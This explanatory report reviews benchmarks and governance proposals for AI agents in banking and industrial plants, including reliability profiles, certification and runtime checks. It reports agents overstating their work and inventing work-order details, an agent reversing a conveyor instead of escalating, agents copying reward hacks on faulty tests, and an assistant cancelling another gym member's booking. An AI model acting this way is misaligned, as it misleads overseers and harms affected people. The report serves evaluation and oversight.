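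At each stage, QuantHarness gives the agent only the information and tools it needs, and later stages can't use a result until the harness has approved it. If a program crashes, an agent may try to fix it by removing a trading condition, which changes the strategy. QuantHarness requires any change to the strategy's meaning to go into the written rules first. It also keeps the intermediate work, including failed versions, so a person can later find where something went wrong.

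Mao and colleagues tested QuantHarness on 97 tasks involving Chinese shares. It succeeded on 88 (90.7%), compared with 72 to 82 for the other systems. The result is encouraging but not independent, because the same researchers designed the harness and the test. Every task also came with explicit rules, whereas a fund manager may make a vague request. A strategy can also follow a request perfectly and still lose money.

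### Public filings and pretend money

Finance Agent's questions are about public companies, whose filings follow standard formats and may well be in the models' training data. An agent inside a bank has to deal with client emails, old spreadsheets and databases that contradict one another. A good score on public filings may not predict how well an agent handles this material, so a bank would need to test the agent on the bank's own past cases.

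*Evaluating Frontier Agents on End-to-End Investment Banking Workflows* describes a more realistic test, developed with 175 investment bankers. The agents receive the kinds of requests senior bankers make, along with industry tools and a data room (the confidential files a company opens to a potential buyer). They must produce financial models, slides and reports.

No real money depends on the answers in any of these tests, so the scores don't reflect what a mistake would cost. On Finance Agent, a valuation slightly outside the permitted rounding can score zero, the same as one that is ten times too high, even though the small error might make no difference to a deal and the large one could ruin it. A payment to the wrong account could be worse than either, because the bank may never get the money back.

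The scores can also make agents look less useful than they are. A bank would normally have a person check an agent's draft, and a flawed draft still saves time if the flaws are easy to find. But a workbook with correct formulas and wrong numbers is slow to check. Vals AI reports how long the agents take (about half an hour per workbook for Claude Fable 5.1) but not how long a person would need to find the errors.

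## What tests on industrial tasks have found

In simulated plants, AI agents handle routine requests fairly well but do much worse with maintenance histories, unexpected events and jobs that share equipment. The most detailed tests of maintenance work use old models, and their data comes from cooling equipment. Two tests from autumn 2026 cover machine control code and a chemical process.

### The AssetOpsBench test

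IBM researchers built AssetOpsBench, which uses records from four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. The current version has 141 queries, which Patel and colleagues wrote with reliability engineers over 18 months. A simulated database holds 2.3 million real sensor readings, 53 records of how equipment fails and about 4,200 work orders spanning 11 years. The researchers deliberately kept the gaps in the readings and the periods when a machine was off.

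Four specialist agents share the work. One fetches sensor data, one links failures to the sensors that can reveal them, and one makes forecasts and looks for anomalies. The fourth analyses work orders by writing code, as CodeReAct does.

The researchers compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In the "agent-as-tool" design, a supervising agent calls one specialist, reads the answer and then decides what to do next. In the "plan-execute" design, a planner writes all the steps in advance, a reviewer checks them and other software runs the plan.

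### From an overheating compressor to a work order

One task is to identify the sensor on Chiller 6 that is most relevant for detecting an overheating compressor. Under plan-execute, the data agent first lists the chiller's sensors. The failure agent then picks out the ones that can detect overheating, and the system writes a summary for the engineer.

That answers the query, but the engineer still has only a sensor's name. To get a work order, the engineer would have to ask the forecasting agent to look for anomalies in that sensor's readings, then ask the work-order agent what technicians did in similar cases and what job it recommends. If the first agent leaves a sensor off the list, the later agents may examine the wrong readings and still produce a convincing draft work order.

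Other queries test whether an agent notices that it can't answer. One asks for a forecast of Chiller 9's energy use in the week of 27 April 2020. The chiller wasn't running from 20 to 25 April, so its power readings were zero and the agent should reply that it has too little data for a forecast. The agent has to look at the readings to tell this query from a very similar one, where it should produce a forecast based on readings from the week of 27 April itself.

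### Scores and common failures

Patel and colleagues tested seven models. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, did best under a supervising agent, completing 65% of the tasks. With plan-execute it completed 38%, and no model exceeded 46% with that method. A supervisor can change course after a surprising result, whereas a fixed plan tends to carry an early mistake through to the end.

Dividing the work among specialists helped a lot. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick completed 59% of the tasks with a supervisor and specialists but only 27% as a single agent with all the tools. The higher scores also depended on someone having written good worked examples of this kind of task for the prompts. On 65 simpler tasks, removing the examples cut GPT-4.1's completion rate from 80% to 33%, and that of Granite, a small IBM model, from 60% to 3%.

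Granite answered 18 of 22 questions about failures and sensors correctly but only 2 of 36 about work orders. A plant could perhaps use a small, cheap model for the first kind of question and a stronger one for the second.

The researchers also examined 881 runs of the supervised design. Flaws in how the system was put together caused the most failures. In about 10% of cases, an agent should have asked for clarification but didn't. After the researchers let specialists ask the supervisor questions, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%.

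An automated search for less familiar problems found 160 cases of poor recovery from errors, 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had done, and 110 cases of confusing or unnecessary output. Overstatement is probably the most serious of these in a plant, because a planner who reads that an agent has checked every chiller has little reason to check them again.

Llama 4 Maverick also graded the answers, including its own. The researchers chose it because its grades matched those of human experts more closely than GPT-4.1's did on a sample of 40 tasks, but it may still have given higher scores to answers in its own style. The main scores come from single attempts, so they don't measure consistency.

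### The 2025 challenge

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 teams registered in autumn 2025 for a competition to improve the AssetOpsBench agents, and 11 received a full ranking. In one track, teams could change how the system planned a task, and in the other, how it carried out the plan. Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so teams could raise their scores only by improving the design.

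Teams developed their entries on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about kinds of equipment the teams hadn't seen.

The winning team, Smart Maintenance Crew, scored 57.0 and the runner-up, WaterLevel, 56.8. The highest possible score was about 90 instead of 100 because one component, meant to carry 10% of the weight, was mistakenly scored from 0 to 1 while the others were scored from 0 to 100. WaterLevel would have won if all the components had used the same scale, so the order of the top two means little.

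In the planning track, the average score fell from 54.0 on the public scenarios to 42.7 on the hidden ones, although teams that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. In the execution track, the average hardly changed, but a team's public score did not predict its hidden score (the correlation was −0.13). The team with the highest public score fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

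Each set has 11 scenarios, so those swings amount to only two or three scenarios. The analysis also had only 13 execution entries and could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a plant manager who watches an agent handle a dozen familiar tasks learns little about how it will do on other equipment.

The best execution entries kept the existing arrangements of agents and added guardrails, such as code that rejected bad responses, cleaned up the output, limited what each agent had to read or switched to a fallback when a step failed. The most common approach in that track was to catch an error and continue with partial results. That makes sense in a competition, but a maintenance planner would need to know which results were missing.

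Agents again had the most difficulty with work orders. The three hardest scenarios in each set were all work-order tasks, and agents invented information in more than 73% of attempts at them.

### Why a database should do the counting

Many of the questions that agents get wrong require counting records or joining them (matching entries in one file with related entries in another). To work out how many events a chiller had in 2019, for example, a model that reads the records has to find every relevant one, interpret its date and keep count across thousands of entries. It may skip a record or count one twice, and the records may not all fit into its context window. A database query applies the same rule to every record and returns the same number each time.

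In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) moved the AssetOpsBench data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores items such as chillers and sensors along with the links between them. A language model translated each question into a database query, the database ran it, and the model put the result into words. With this set-up, GPT-4 passed 82% of 139 scenarios, compared with 65% for the original design.

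The real gain is probably smaller than 17 percentage points, because the two figures come from different scoring methods. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used IBM's grading instructions, GPT-4.1 scored 71% with the graph, compared with IBM's 65% without it. Even then, they used a different model from IBM's as the judge. They also revised their prompts using the same scenarios on which they reported results. Their first version passed only 55%, partly because it gave the model a misleading description of the database. Fixing that was reasonable, but repeated revision can also tailor a system to the test questions.

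A version with no language model, which matched questions to answers programmed in advance, had a reported pass rate of 99%. It did not consult the graph for 53 of the 139 scenarios. The 99% is best read as what programmers can achieve when they already know the questions.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also build the graph database they tested, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare it with an ordinary relational database, which can count and join records too. Their results therefore support using a database more than using a graph database in particular.

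A database will also run a badly written query. If old records call the same machine "CH06", "Chiller-6" and "Chiller #6", a search for one of those names will return an exact number that is too low. But an engineer can read the query and spot the mistake, which is much harder when a model has arrived at the number by reading records. Some tasks can't be written as queries. The graph system passed only 8 of 20 scenarios in one group that combined several kinds of work, mainly because 12 of them needed forecasts or anomaly detection.

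### Matching sensors to failures

A maintenance agent also needs to know which sensor would reveal a given fault. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests this knowledge with 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of equipment, including pumps, turbines and transformers. The answers come largely from tables in international standards. For example, a question might be which measurement is most relevant to a fault in an electric motor's rotor windings, and the right answer would be current.

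On the 2,667 questions with a single right answer, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 60%. Three human experts also averaged 60% on a selection of the questions. The experts' low scores suggest that some questions are ambiguous or that the tables differ from what engineers do in practice.

The researchers then shuffled and relabelled the answer options and had a model reword the questions. Accuracy fell to 44% for o1 and from 54% to 24% for Llama 4 Scout. The drop for o1 was mainly because it more often picked a wrong option along with the right one. It hadn't been told that only one option was right, so the drop somewhat overstates its failure to understand. A list with one unnecessary sensor is more useful to a technician than one that omits the right sensor.

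In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) compared language models with a simple search on the same questions. The search looked for similar questions with known answers and chose the option that best matched them. Damarla and Zhu also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it further on example questions and answers.

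| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions with altered options |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning | 55% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 88% | 41% |

The 88% score probably overstates what the fine-tuned model knows. Constantinides and colleagues generated all the questions from a limited number of templates, and Damarla and Zhu split them at random into training and test sets, so many test questions probably closely resembled training questions. That would explain why a plain search did so well, and why every method did so much worse once the wording and options changed.

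The right answers are mostly in published tables, so a plant could have its agent look them up rather than recall them. The agent would still need to identify the equipment and the fault correctly.

### Commands for a laboratory production line

In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation at the University of Stuttgart, Xia (2026) connected agents to a small production system in a laboratory. The agents worked through a digital twin, a software representation of the equipment that stays synchronized with it. The twin gives the model a text description of the equipment's current state and provides functions the model can call, such as one that runs a conveyor.

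In one experiment, people gave the agents 50 tasks in ordinary language, and 88% of the resulting plans ran successfully and achieved their goal. In another, the agents were given 100 cases, and in each they had to read a series of events and choose the next command. GPT-4o chose correctly in 81% of them. It got every routine case right but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors.

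In one exception, a conveyor failed to move forward. The right command was to alert a supervisor, but the model ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. On a real line, that could damage a product or injure someone reaching in to fix the conveyor. Human raters gave the model's explanation three out of five for plausibility. Across all the exceptions, GPT-4o's explanations averaged four out of five even though most of its commands were wrong, so a supervisor couldn't safely approve commands just because their explanations sounded plausible.

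After fine-tuning on examples of events and correct commands, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right. The published percentages imply that about 32 of these were exceptions. By the 3/n rule, 32 cases without an error are only enough to conclude that the error rate on exceptions is below about 9%. Xia also warns that fine-tuning needs examples that represent what the system will face. Such examples are hard to collect for exceptions, many of which nobody anticipated.

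The experiments used models that are now old, and people monitored the equipment throughout. Xia recommends keeping a person in charge and leaving simple, repetitive tasks to conventional controllers.

### Programs that control machines

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on code for programmable logic controllers. They ran each program against a simulated plant, where its commands moved machines and workpieces and simulated sensors reported the new state back to the program.

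This catches mistakes that are easy to miss when reading code. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises a lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper is slightly slow, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program should have waited for a sensor to confirm the grip.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, which the researchers based on real industrial projects and had four practitioners review. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks involve several functions within one job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

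| Task | Difficulty | Completed | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving equipment | Easy | 73% | 2% |
| Moving equipment | Medium | 76% | 7% |
| Moving equipment | Hard | 16% | 65% |
| Handling workpieces | Easy | 98% | 0% |
| Handling workpieces | Medium | 93% | 2% |
| Handling workpieces | Hard | 28% | 32% |

The other five models also did far worse on hard tasks. A program could finish its task and still break a safety rule, for example by moving a machine at a forbidden moment, so the researchers counted task completion and safety violations separately. Of GPT-5.5's programs that passed a basic check of their format and connections, 37% still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

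The models had to write each program without running or correcting it. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 in four systems that revise their code, as Siemens's agent does, but found no consistent improvement. In one case, the program waited for a receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before releasing it, but the device could confirm this only after the release. The checks the system wrote contained the same mistake, so the faulty program passed them.

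Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.5 and may well do better on the hard tasks, but this would need to be tested on the benchmark.

### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested agents on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. The agents monitor the process, diagnose faults and respond as an operator would, for example by starting a standby pump when the main one fails. They can't override the plant's 11 safety functions, which shut the process down if it becomes dangerous.

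The researchers ran 20 fault scenarios. When nobody intervened, 18 ended in a plant stop, with an estimated loss of $399,000. When the system checked the agents' actions, agents using three of the four small models tested cut the stops to between 5 and 8 and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. With the weakest model, there were 7 to 15 stops, depending on how the system checked the actions.

In four scenarios, the plant lost cooling to a condenser, and none of the single actions that the researchers evaluated could have prevented a stop. If those four were among the five stops in the best result, the agents could have avoided only one of the five.

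That is a good result for small models, but a plant with nobody at the controls is an easy baseline to beat. Real plants have operators, and simple automatic rules can start a standby pump. Comparing the agents with either would show much better what they add. The number of stops also measures lost production rather than danger, because the safety functions are supposed to stop production when something goes wrong.

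### Whether the results carry over to a real plant

Even within maintenance, results for one type of equipment are a poor guide to results for another. When Patel and colleagues tried the AssetOpsBench agents on further tasks, the agents were almost perfect on 42 scenarios from a maintenance product already in use, but completed only 27% of 15 scenarios about compressors on metro trains. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) extends the benchmark to power transformers, which should make it less dependent on chillers.

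Agents are probably better now than these results suggest, especially at writing queries and code, because the tests used older models. Testing in simulation, however, may make agents look better than they are. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists changing environments and complex physical constraints among the obstacles to using general-purpose agents in factories, and simulators include only some of these. PLCWorld doesn't model contact forces or bending, so a gripper in the simulation can't crush a part. OperAItor uses altered chemistry, and when it tests an action in simulation before carrying it out, the simulation matches the plant exactly, whereas models of real plants are never that accurate.

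None of these tests took place on a working production line, and none checked a recommended repair against what the technician found inside the machine. A plant could run that check by recording the agent's diagnosis before each repair and comparing it with the technician's findings over many months.

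## Stating and verifying the limits of a deployed agent

A high test score doesn't establish that an agent will be reliable at a particular bank or plant, because the tester chose the harness, the tools and the data. Suppose two banks use the same model to repair payments, and it picks the wrong country 1% of the time at both. The agent can only propose corrections at one bank, but at the other it has a login that can also release payments, so some payments with the wrong country are sent before anyone checks them.

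The harness can also change how often things go wrong. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites research in which changing the harness sometimes made more difference than changing the model, and could reverse a ranking of models. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness in 128 simulated workflows. The models' safety rankings changed substantially between harnesses, and some agents did well on their tasks while working unsafely.

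The software around a model, called its harness, doesn't always have a large effect on safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which covers about 60,000 results from six models, found that the harness by itself explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. But one simple harness, which splits a task into pieces and combines the answers, caused roughly one extra failure for every 14 attempts. A firm therefore can't tell from an average over many harnesses whether its own causes extra failures.

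### What the claim covers

Hsu and colleagues propose that firms write an Agent Reliability Profile for each deployment. This is a short signed document claiming that the agent works reliably within stated limits. For a deployment D, they write the limits as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

| Part | Meaning | What would prove the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier | Logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex |
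| O | Operating domain: the task, data, customers and jurisdiction | The agent carries on with a case from outside the domain |
| A⁺ and A⁻ | Permitted and prohibited classes of action | The agent's login allows an action that isn't on the permitted list |
| C | Control envelope: the safeguards around the agent | A safeguard in the documents is missing from the running software |

The scope has four axes, with the two lists of actions counted as one. The finished Profile, P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}, adds to the scope S(D) the evidence (E), the minimum conditions the agent must meet (F), the conditions under which the claim stays valid (V), and details of who issued it and how (I).

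The safeguards in the control envelope can come from a catalogue of 55, which range from spending caps to a tested off switch. Hsu and colleagues leave the firm and its regulators to choose among them, so a Profile can accurately describe an agent whose safeguards are too weak.

### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how much they can lead to.

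| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
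| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Multiplies what the agent can do |

The list isn't strictly ordered by reversibility, since a bank can unblock a card (A8) more easily than it can take back an email (A7). A list like this is still useful because a bank can check it against the logins and permissions it already manages.

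Several agents together can do things that none can do alone. One might retrieve a client's details, another prepare a transfer and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues would list the combined action in the whole system's Profile and test the system as a unit.

### Floors and levels of evidence

A floor is a pass-or-fail condition that good results elsewhere can't offset. Hsu and colleagues require, as a floor, that an agent drafting reports on suspicious transactions not invent facts. How much a pass means depends on the number of tests, which they don't specify.

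The evidence behind a Profile has one of three levels. At Level 1 (asserted), the firm compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent, and a named owner signs the result. Even this can reveal a problem, such as a login that can write when the policy specifies read-only access. At Level 2 (validated), the firm tests the agent in the firm's own environment. At Level 3 (verified), a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs the report. An assessor can also run the agent in a shared test environment so that firms can compare results, but this doesn't raise the level, because a shared environment differs from the one where the agent works.

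Each axis has its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four:

L = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

Suppose an independent firm has verified everything about a payments agent except its tier, for which the bank only asserts that people review each payment. The four levels are 1, 3, 3 and 3, and the overall level is the lowest, 1. The claim is true only if all four parts are true, so strong evidence about permissions can't make up for weak evidence about reviewers. An average of 2.5 would hide the fact that nobody has tested the reviewers. Even the minimum can overstate the evidence, because if each part were 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the whole claim would be only about 81% likely. The Profile also shows all four levels, so a reader can see which part needs work.

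### A profile for a payment-repair agent

This example describes an imaginary bank whose agent does work like BNY's. It follows the structure that Hsu and colleagues propose, but the details and numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent reliably proposes corrections to payment addresses within the limits below |
| Deployment | One named version of the model and harness, with its tools and login as of 1 December 2026; the owner is the head of payment operations |
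| Tier | T2; a person approves every correction |
| Operating domain | Cross-border payments by US business clients that lack a valid country code or have a malformed address |
| Permitted actions | A1 to A5: read records, compare addresses, draft a correction, pass unclear cases to a person and save the draft |
| Prohibited actions | A6 to A12, including applying its own correction, contacting the client and releasing money |
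| Controls | A login that can't release payments; a review screen that shows the original address; a log of every tool call; a daily cap on corrections |
| Floors | No attempt at a prohibited action in any test; no wrong country in 3,000 past payments with known answers; escalation of all 200 test payments whose records don't reveal the country |
| Evidence | Tier, Level 1; domain, Level 2; actions, Level 3; controls, Level 2; overall, Level 1 |
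| Out of scope | Payments by individuals, sanctions checks, and changes to amounts or account numbers |
| Valid for | One month, unless a change voids the claim sooner |
| Voided by | A new model or harness version, a new tool, wider access, a removed control, a new type of payment or a new owner |
| Open finding | Nobody has tested whether reviewers catch planted mistakes |

If the agent made no country errors in 3,000 payments, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its error rate. At 2,000 payments a day, it could propose the wrong country up to twice a day. Reviewers have to catch these errors, and the bank has only asserted that they do. This is a good reason for the low overall level, even though an independent firm has verified the agent's permissions.

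### A profile for a maintenance agent

The next example goes beyond the proposal, which covers only finance. The imaginary agent resembles IBM's CodeReAct.

| Part | Entry (adapted for industry) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent reliably proposes inspections and repairs within the limits below |
| Deployment | One named version of the model, harness, tools and login at one site; the owner is the maintenance manager |
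| Tier | T2; a planner approves every work order |
| Operating domain | Cooling faults in 11 listed chillers, with working sensors |
| Permitted actions | A1 to A5: read copied sensor data, analyse it, draft a work order, escalate and save the draft |
| Prohibited actions | A6 to A12, including releasing work orders, closing alerts and ordering parts; also an added class, any command to equipment |
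| Controls | No route from the agent to the OT network; independent safety functions on each chiller; a fixed model version, recorded with every recommendation |
| Floors | No attempt to command equipment; no forecast from missing data; no claim to have checked a machine whose data it didn't read; an inspection recommended in all 60 recorded cases that ended in a breakdown |
| Evidence | Tier, Level 2; domain, Level 1; actions, Level 2; controls, Level 2; overall, Level 1 |
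| Out of scope | Other sites, other equipment and any decision about safety |
| Valid for | One month, unless a change voids the claim sooner |
| Voided by | A new model version, a replaced sensor, an added chiller, changed control software, a new tool or a connection to the OT network |
| Open finding | The recorded breakdowns come from only four of the 11 chillers |

Some of these entries follow *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which recommends keeping the model version fixed, replaying recorded faults at every update and drawing an explicit boundary between OT and office systems. In the tutorial, a replay passes if a separate check accepts the agent's proposal, even if the wording differs from an earlier answer, since two differently worded work orders may be equally good.

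The added class is necessary because reversing a command to a machine may not reverse its effects. Switching a pump back off does not undo an injury to the technician who was working on it. Breakdowns are also rarer than faulty payments, so there is less evidence. Even 60 successes out of 60 only support the claim that the miss rate is below about 5%.

Another weakness of the action classes is that they grade what an agent does, while a maintenance agent's worst mistake may be to recommend doing nothing. That recommendation counts as A4, "fully reversible", but the chance to prevent a breakdown may be gone by the time anyone notices the mistake. Banks face the same problem when an agent misses a case of money laundering. The floor on recorded breakdowns partly addresses this weakness, because it tests for harm from inaction.

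### How a claim expires while the agent keeps running

Hsu and colleagues use one month as the limit in their examples. They also suggest a stricter rule that would revoke every Profile after a fixed number of days unless the firm renews it.

A new model version is the most obvious reason to retest an agent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined several model updates on six tests and found that an update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail cases it used to handle. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which cases would fail, so a bank has to rerun its important cases after an update.

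Sometimes a firm doesn't know that anything has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed a security-related test the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the provider's systems. A single failure could also be chance, because models' output varies from run to run.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a bank's ordinary change control can miss a provider's new release, because nobody at the bank made the change. It proposes suspending the agent immediately until the agent passes new tests. This is safe but disruptive, since staff would have to take over the agent's work. Where the provider still offers the old version, a firm can avoid this interruption by testing the new one before switching.

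An agent's tools and credentials can also come to give it access that the claim about its limits doesn't cover. If someone connects the payment-repair agent to email so that it can read clients' replies, the same tool may let it send messages (A7). Or an administrator may expand the permissions of a login that the agent shares with another project. The agent would still pass the old tests, because none of them uses the new access.

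Changes in the data are harder to notice because they can happen without anyone altering the agent. The bank might win a large client whose suppliers use an unfamiliar address format, or a chiller's sensor might slowly drift. Most of the changes that Hsu and colleagues list as voiding a Profile are changes to the set-up, which software can detect. To find a change in the data, someone has to keep comparing recent cases with the tested ones. Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk will remain between checks.

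### One faulty component in many agents

Many banks build agents on a shared platform, as BNY does with Eliza. If the platform's standard login template grants too much access, every agent that uses the template has the same fault. Each agent's Profile may still look fine, because nobody assessed the template separately.

Hsu and colleagues therefore want the platform to have its own Profile. This Profile would include, for example, the claim that no agent on the platform can exceed T2 or reach data outside its authorised area. A single counterexample would disprove the claim and void the Profile of every agent that depends on it. The claim covers only containment, so an agent could stay within the platform's limits and still do poor work.

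A shared Profile saves a lot of testing but concentrates risk. At a bank with thousands of agents, one fault could void thousands of Profiles at once. The bank would then have to stop the agents or run them without valid assurance, so it would be wise to decide in advance which agents it can do without.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Agents can also influence one another without any change to their models or permissions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

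Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which the software labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A firm that tested these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team.

Part of the effect came from the instructions, which included a sentence telling agents in teams that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Testing a single agent could have revealed this part of the effect if the test had used the team's exact instructions.

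Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already marked it as accepted.

The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, but about four fifths of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every task was a programming problem, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. A fresh agent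 that took over with only its predecessor's notes was hardly more likely to cheat than usual.

Nobody has yet shown the same effect among payment or maintenance agents. But a payment agent could fill in "US" whenever the country is missing, because the format check accepts it, and other agents could copy the trick from a shared record. To test for this, a bank could put a few wrong corrections that pass the check in the record and see whether its agents imitate them.

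### The case for the Profile, and its cost

Hsu and colleagues circulated their draft in September 2026. By early December, no firm appears to have published a Profile for a real deployment, and no one appears to have published a detailed outside assessment. The first, modest test of the proposal is whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.

Three of the six authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit group that develops AI benchmarks and sponsors the proposal. Hsu, a former acting head of a US banking regulator, co-chairs its finance working group. Non-profit sponsorship reduces commercial conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them, because many of the group's members are technology companies that would benefit if banks bought more agents.

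Cost is probably the biggest obstacle. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body that monitors financial stability, attributes the small scale of existing schemes to high start-up costs and doubts about whether regulators will recognise the results. Hsu and colleagues expect Levels 1 and 2 to be cheap and would reserve Level 3 for riskier agents. But if a Level 3 claim lasts only a month and every renewal needs a full independent test, one agent would need at least 12 of these tests a year. The scheme may depend on identifying changes that need only a partial retest. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open question, and they haven't settled who would qualify as an independent assessor.

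Hsu and colleagues present the Profile as a complement to other governance. It doesn't cover fairness, consumer law or whether cybersecurity is adequate. A lending agent could have a Level 3 Profile and still discriminate against applicants.

Even so, the levels that take little effort seem worth trying. Writing down what an agent must not do, then comparing that list with what its login permits, requires no new science and could reveal a dangerous permission before the agent uses it.

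### Rival schemes

MLCommons (2025) also has a scheme for whole products, the Agentic Product Maturity Ladder. A product moves up the ladder by meeting a series of reliability thresholds on a specific task. Hsu and colleagues would accept a product's result as evidence in a Profile, but not as a replacement for the Profile, because the bank chooses the product's settings. The Responsible AI Institute has launched a bank-led rival, TrustX for Financial Services, whose working group plans a controlled testing environment and an openly licensed registry.

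Vendors can already obtain AIUC-1, a certificate launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, considers it useful evidence but notes that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. The vendor also chooses the auditor. The start-up behind AIUC-1 wrote the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the start-up also helps vendors fix gaps before testing them. Its founders argue that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm.

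Certification of industrial AI has begun as well. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026), an American testing company, issued its first certificates under UL 3115, its own requirements for AI-based products. One went to an agent from the energy company Qcells that forecasts supply and demand at data centres, coordinates equipment and advises operators. The scheme can also cover software that detects faults in machinery, according to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*. The evaluation includes the product's design, test evidence and ways for users to override it. UL Solutions' announcement gives no error rates for the certified products.

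Some certificates, such as those issued under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, cover an organisation's management rather than a particular agent. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) states that such a certificate doesn't guarantee the safety or performance of any specific system. TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German testing company, has issued its first certificate under a standard for AI in vehicles, and it also covers a carmaker's management processes.

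Standards specifically for industrial agents are unfinished. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65*, listed a series on such agents, IEC 63718, as in progress in May. Belliardi, who is secretary of the international committee responsible for industrial automation standards, gave the personal view that testing of autonomous agents "is still in its infancy". Meanwhile, agents in factories must meet the existing safety and cybersecurity standards. A planned standard on AI and safety, ISO/IEC 22440, is to include examples in which a safety function that doesn't use AI protects people from an AI system's mistakes, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. This would let a plant limit the harm from an agent's bad decisions even when it can't predict how often they will happen.

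## Automatic checks before an action takes effect

A written limit constrains an agent only if something enforces it. A runtime check tests each action after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect. For example, when an agent requests a payment, separate software compares the request with fixed limits, then allows the payment, blocks it or sends it to a person. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, which isn't specific to finance, adds a fourth outcome, "warn", in which the action goes ahead but is flagged for later review.

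### Why the limits belong outside the model

Writing limits into an agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within them. Instructions are only more text in the prompt, and a model can misread them or reach its goal in a way they don't mention.

SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking system didn't check whether whoever sent a request had authority to cancel other members' places. The agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, moving him from fourth to third, and couldn't undo the cancellation. A brokerage would have an equivalent weakness if it showed an order limit on the customer's screen but didn't enforce it on its server. The same commentary cites British government tests in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across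 122 runs.

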